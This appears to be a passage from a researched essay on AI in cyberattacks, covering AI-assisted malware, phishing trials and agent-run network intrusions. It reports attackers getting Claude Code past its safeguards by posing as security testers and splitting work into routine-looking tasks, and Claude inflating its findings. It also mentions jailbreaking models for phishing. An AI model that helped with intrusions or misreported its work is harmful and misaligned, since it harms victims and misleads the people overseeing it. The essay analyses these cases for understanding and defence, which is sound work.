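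This helps the attackers avoid detection, because a scanner can't find commands that are not yet in the file. But the requests are in plain English, so an analyst who recovers them can see exactly what the attackers wanted, which DeepLocker was built to prevent. PROMPTSTEAL also stops working properly if it loses its connection to the model, and Google thought it probably relied on stolen access tokens, which Hugging Face could cancel. Billy Leonard of Google told Axios that his team was closely watching the use of an open model. Google can close accounts that misuse Gemini, but it can't cut off access to a model that attackers can download and run on their own servers.

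PromptLock was an experiment by Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues, as NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains. They uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-powered ransomware* reports that the security company ESET found it there without knowing where it came from. On 27 August 2025 ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which used a freely available language model to write its scripts while running. The scripts could steal or encrypt files on Windows, Linux or macOS.

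ESET itself had judged PromptLock to be a proof of concept. In a 3 September update to *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), ESET maintained that PromptLock was still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That describes the technology fairly, but PromptLock is not evidence that criminals were using such ransomware. Unit 42 later found many proofs of concept among its 405 samples, including ransomware that demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could have recovered the money.

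The malware most similar to DeepLocker is a dropper that Unit 42 described in March 2026. It sends details of the infected computer, including the running programs and the time since the last restart, to OpenAI's GPT-4 and prompts it to judge whether running the payload would be safe. If the reply is yes, the dropper launches Sliver, a tool that security testers use to control computers remotely. In one recorded run, the reply was no, with 90% confidence, because the computer was running a well-known monitoring program.

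Here, as in DeepLocker, a model's output determines whether the payload runs. But the dropper uses the model to avoid investigators rather than to find a particular victim, and it decrypts its payload before querying GPT-4, so an analyst can recover the payload whatever GPT-4 answers. Unit 42 thought the method might still conceal which programs or settings the malware's author was worried about. The dropper closely resembles malware Deep Instinct had imagined in 2019, with a trained classifier for recognising researchers' machines, except that the dropper's model runs on OpenAI's servers. Unit 42 found the sample through public sources and reported no victims.

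In the same article, Unit 42 examined a data-stealing program whose use of AI was mostly for show. The program prompts GPT-3.5 to name a technique for avoiding detection. It writes the name in a log file, then logs the AI integration as "100% OPERATIONAL", but it never uses the technique.

PromptSpy, Android malware that ESET (2026) announced in February, puts a model to more practical use. It lets an attacker see and control a victim's phone. Phones differ in layout, so a fixed series of taps that works on one may fail on another. PromptSpy therefore sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and follows Gemini's instructions for pinning the malicious app so that the user can't easily close it. ESET thought the campaign was aimed mainly at Argentina, but it had seen no infections among its own customers and said PromptSpy might be a proof of concept. Google Threat Intelligence Group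 examined the malware in May 2026 and found that Gemini received its goal separately from the main instructions. The group concluded that the makers had probably planned other uses.

### Why attackers may not need DeepLocker

No known public report up to December 2026 describes an attack that used a neural network to lock a payload to one victim. Unit 42 wrote in March 2026 that it knew of no malware in the wild that used AI running on the victim's own computer to direct an attack, and that attackers still found it very difficult to build models into malware or install them on a target's machine. QUIETVAULT, a program in Google's list that criminals have used in real operations, comes close. It steals software developers' access tokens and then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. Its makers therefore did not have to supply a model, but they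 did not use the AI to choose a victim or lock a payload.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for ordinary malware, because a successful DeepLocker would look harmless on every computer but one. Still, Kaspersky noticed Gauss and its encrypted payload without being able to decrypt it. A widely distributed copy of DeepLocker would also contain a block of encrypted data that somebody might eventually question.

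Attackers also have simpler ways to get what DeepLocker offers. Unit 42 noted that malware traditionally decides whether to run by checking lists of permitted and forbidden programs, which is efficient and needs no model. A spy who knows something exact about the target's computer can use a lock like Gauss's, with little risk of a mistaken match. Most criminals have no reason to pick out one person among millions, since they earn more when ransomware runs on every computer it reaches. In August 2026 Unit 42 reported that the few AI-related samples on its customers' machines were not concentrated in any industry or country, which suggested opportunistic attacks, though those records end in June 2025.

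Even attackers who target particular people can usually approach them directly. APT28 emailed PROMPTSTEAL to Ukrainian officials, rather than hiding it in an app used by millions and waiting for one of them to appear on camera.

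## AI-written phishing and faster attacks

An attacker who targets a specific person by email, as APT28 did, needs a message that person will believe. In its May 2019 blog post, Caspi's company, Deep Instinct, warned that AI could write such messages in bulk. Caspi himself is not known to have commented on AI-written phishing, and his 2022 argument was about the speed of attacks.

### The labour behind a convincing message

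Ordinary phishing sends one deceptive message to many people and is profitable even though very few respond. Spear-phishing deceives a larger share of its targets, but somebody has to choose people worth deceiving, research their work and acquaintances, and write each of them a plausible message. Deep Instinct took this list of tasks almost word for word from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might misuse AI. The company added that text-generating models could do the work "at a much larger scale, and in an autonomous way".

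According to the 2018 report, attackers had to trade off how many people they reached against the share they deceived, and automation would ease that tradeoff. More people could take up spear-phishing, including those who didn't speak the victim's language. Attackers could also become less selective, because a person who isn't worth half an hour of skilled work may still be worth spending a few cents on. As AI improved, chatbots might win a victim's trust over a long conversation or pose as someone else on a video call.

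This argument requires AI-written messages to be much cheaper than human ones. It doesn't require them to be better, or even as good.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured the cost and success of AI phishing in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected to receive marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. In the group sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked on a link, compared with 54% of those sent an email by human experts and 54% of those sent emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent on its own. When a person could correct the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

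Each group had only about 25 people, so a single click changed the rate by about four percentage points, and the trial can't show that the AI and the experts were equally good. The experts also wrote one email about research opportunities for their whole group, while the AI tailored a message to each person. The difference in effort is much clearer. Doing the AI's work by hand for four targets took the researchers about 34 minutes per person, while the automated system cost about four cents per email. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, published in a journal in June 2026, reports the same trial, with the same participants and click rates.

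Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested 108 older volunteers from two groups in California. They sent 268 AI-written emails, one of which offered free coffee at a charity event. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% per email sent. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The trial shows that AI-written phishing can deceive older people, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so it does not show whether AI-written phishing works better than human-written phishing.

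Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial on the 7,741 employees of a German university. Given only an email address, their system searched the web for it, wrote a short profile of the person from the first five results, picked a suitable invented sender, such as a conference organiser, and wrote the email. It sent personalised emails to 3,310 people, and 330 of them (10.0%) clicked. The click rate was 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a person. But when a senior researcher wrote personalised emails by hand, 24 of the 99 recipients (24.2%) clicked.

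Czybik and colleagues concluded that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, which is probably too high. Most people who received the generic emails had no public information online, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected how often they clicked. Among employees who did have public information, the generic AI email had click rates of 5.6% to 7.6%, and the human-written one 3.3% to 6.1%. Each rate comes from only about 100 people, but together they suggest that personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

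Employees with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the rest, apparently because the models paraphrased long profiles and left out the concrete details that make a message convincing.

The expert's large lead is hard to reconcile with the tie in the 2024 trial. The results may differ because the expert now wrote to each person individually. It may also matter that the German trial used small models running on a single graphics processor, while Heiding and colleagues used leading commercial ones. Human writers also did better in an earlier trial by Heiding on 112 people, in which their emails got up to 79% of recipients to click, compared with up to 44% for GPT-4's. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026.

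The German click rates might well be higher in a real attack, because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, but this probably made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers tested on it.

Even the weaker AI emails support the 2018 argument. They cost three cents each and had a click rate of 10%, so an attacker would pay about 30 cents per click. The expert spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. An attacker who needs one particular person would still do better with the expert, but one who needs any employee of a large organisation would do better with the AI.

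These trials did not measure how many people who clicked would go on to hand over money or a password. Researchers have good reason to stop at the click, or not to send the messages at all. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites ethical concerns as the reason for having participants rate AI-written messages instead of sending such messages to real targets.

### Belief and evidence about AI's role

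Criminals use language models for fraud. Heiding and Lermen worked with the Reuters journalist Poppy McPherson, who documented people abducted and forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, using the models to deceive victims. It is much harder to say how common such fraud is, because recipients usually can't tell whether a model wrote a message.

For a 2023 survey commissioned by Deep Instinct, Sapio Research questioned more than 650 senior security staff in the United States. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports that 75% had seen attacks increase over the past year, and that 85% attributed the increase to attackers using generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. The survey can't establish whether that attribution was correct, because security staff can count the attacks on their own networks but rarely see the tools used to prepare them. ChatGPT had been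 public for about a year at most, and Deep Instinct sold a defence against such attacks.

The FBI received about 115,000 phishing complaints in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023, according to Heiding and colleagues. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and the totals don't separate AI-written messages from the rest.

### Half a million attacks a day

In his March 2022 talk in London, Caspi said most companies had hundreds of employees analysing threats by hand. Calcalist quotes him calling this "an irresponsible task when there are half a million new attacks every day".

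If analysts spent five minutes on each attack, half a million attacks a day would take about 41,700 hours of work, or roughly 5,200 eight-hour shifts.

But security companies' software blocks what it recognises, groups similar files and leaves people only the cases it can't place. In 2016 Caspi himself said that more than 99% of new threats were small mutations of known malware. If software handled all of those, fewer than 5,000 new threats a day would remain. At five minutes each, they would take about 52 shifts across the whole security industry. Really new malware would take longer to examine, but even at an hour each the work would fill 625 shifts, about an eighth of the original total.

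People do little of the sorting at Caspi's own company, Deep Instinct. He said in the same talk that it had 400 employees and scanned more than a billion files a day, or more than 2.5 million per employee. The total seems likely to count new malware files, as his earlier figures did. If so, the word "attacks" is also misleading, because each file is counted once whether it reaches a million computers or none.

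Caspi's argument about delay was better supported. Software can sort files in bulk, but if a person has to approve the response, an intruder may have minutes or hours to go further. Attackers used to face a similar limit, because somebody had to type the commands and read the results. AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions, have begun to remove that limit.

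### An espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

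The attackers chose the targets, and a system they had built divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked like routine security work, and the attackers posed as employees of security firms doing legitimate tests. Claude mapped the target's network, searched for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person reviewed the findings and decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected login details, tried them on other systems, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value. Deep Instinct had predicted this kind of sorting in 2019.

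Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. At the busiest times, Claude carried out several operations a second, far faster than people could. The attackers relied mostly on freely available security-testing tools, so the main novelty was the automation.

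Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Critics complained that Anthropic published no technical traces, such as internet addresses or malware fingerprints, that other defenders could have used to check its account and look for the same attackers. The estimate of 80% to 90% therefore depends on Anthropic's reading of its own records. It also measures the amount of work rather than its importance, since people still chose the targets and approved the break-ins and the final thefts. Anthropic has a commercial interest, because its report recommends using AI for defence and the company sells AI. But the report also embarrassed Anthropic, because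 the spies had used its product.

### Attacks in 2026

For most of 2026, British officials expected more attacks than they saw. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers had since issued security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* reported that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered weaknesses.

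On 24 November the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving agent software designed for authorised security tests. Attackers ran it on cheap open models or bought access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. The software attracting most attention was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission.

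The November statement doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Attacks that use AI can become more common without much change in the total if AI is replacing attackers' older tools. Although "a marked rise" is not a count, the NCSC's view is better evidence than Deep Instinct's survey because it comes from people who handle incidents.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals. This fits Caspi's argument about speed better than his claim that attackers were using AI in "unique" ways.

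AI agents also broke into real systems in the summer of 2026 without any criminal directing them. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. These intrusions don't show how often criminals use such agents.

### The British tests of December 2026

The clearest measurements of what AI agents can do come from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, called Zero Energy. Unlike in earlier tests, it had not planted a way in.

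GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

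Progress had been rapid. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

The institute said the December results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking ability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that, without human help, can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

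The tests measured what the models can do and aren't evidence of criminal use. The institute switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The missing team matters most for Caspi's argument that people respond too slowly, because a typical run lasted about 15 hours and an alert team would have had time to notice the intruder and shut it out.
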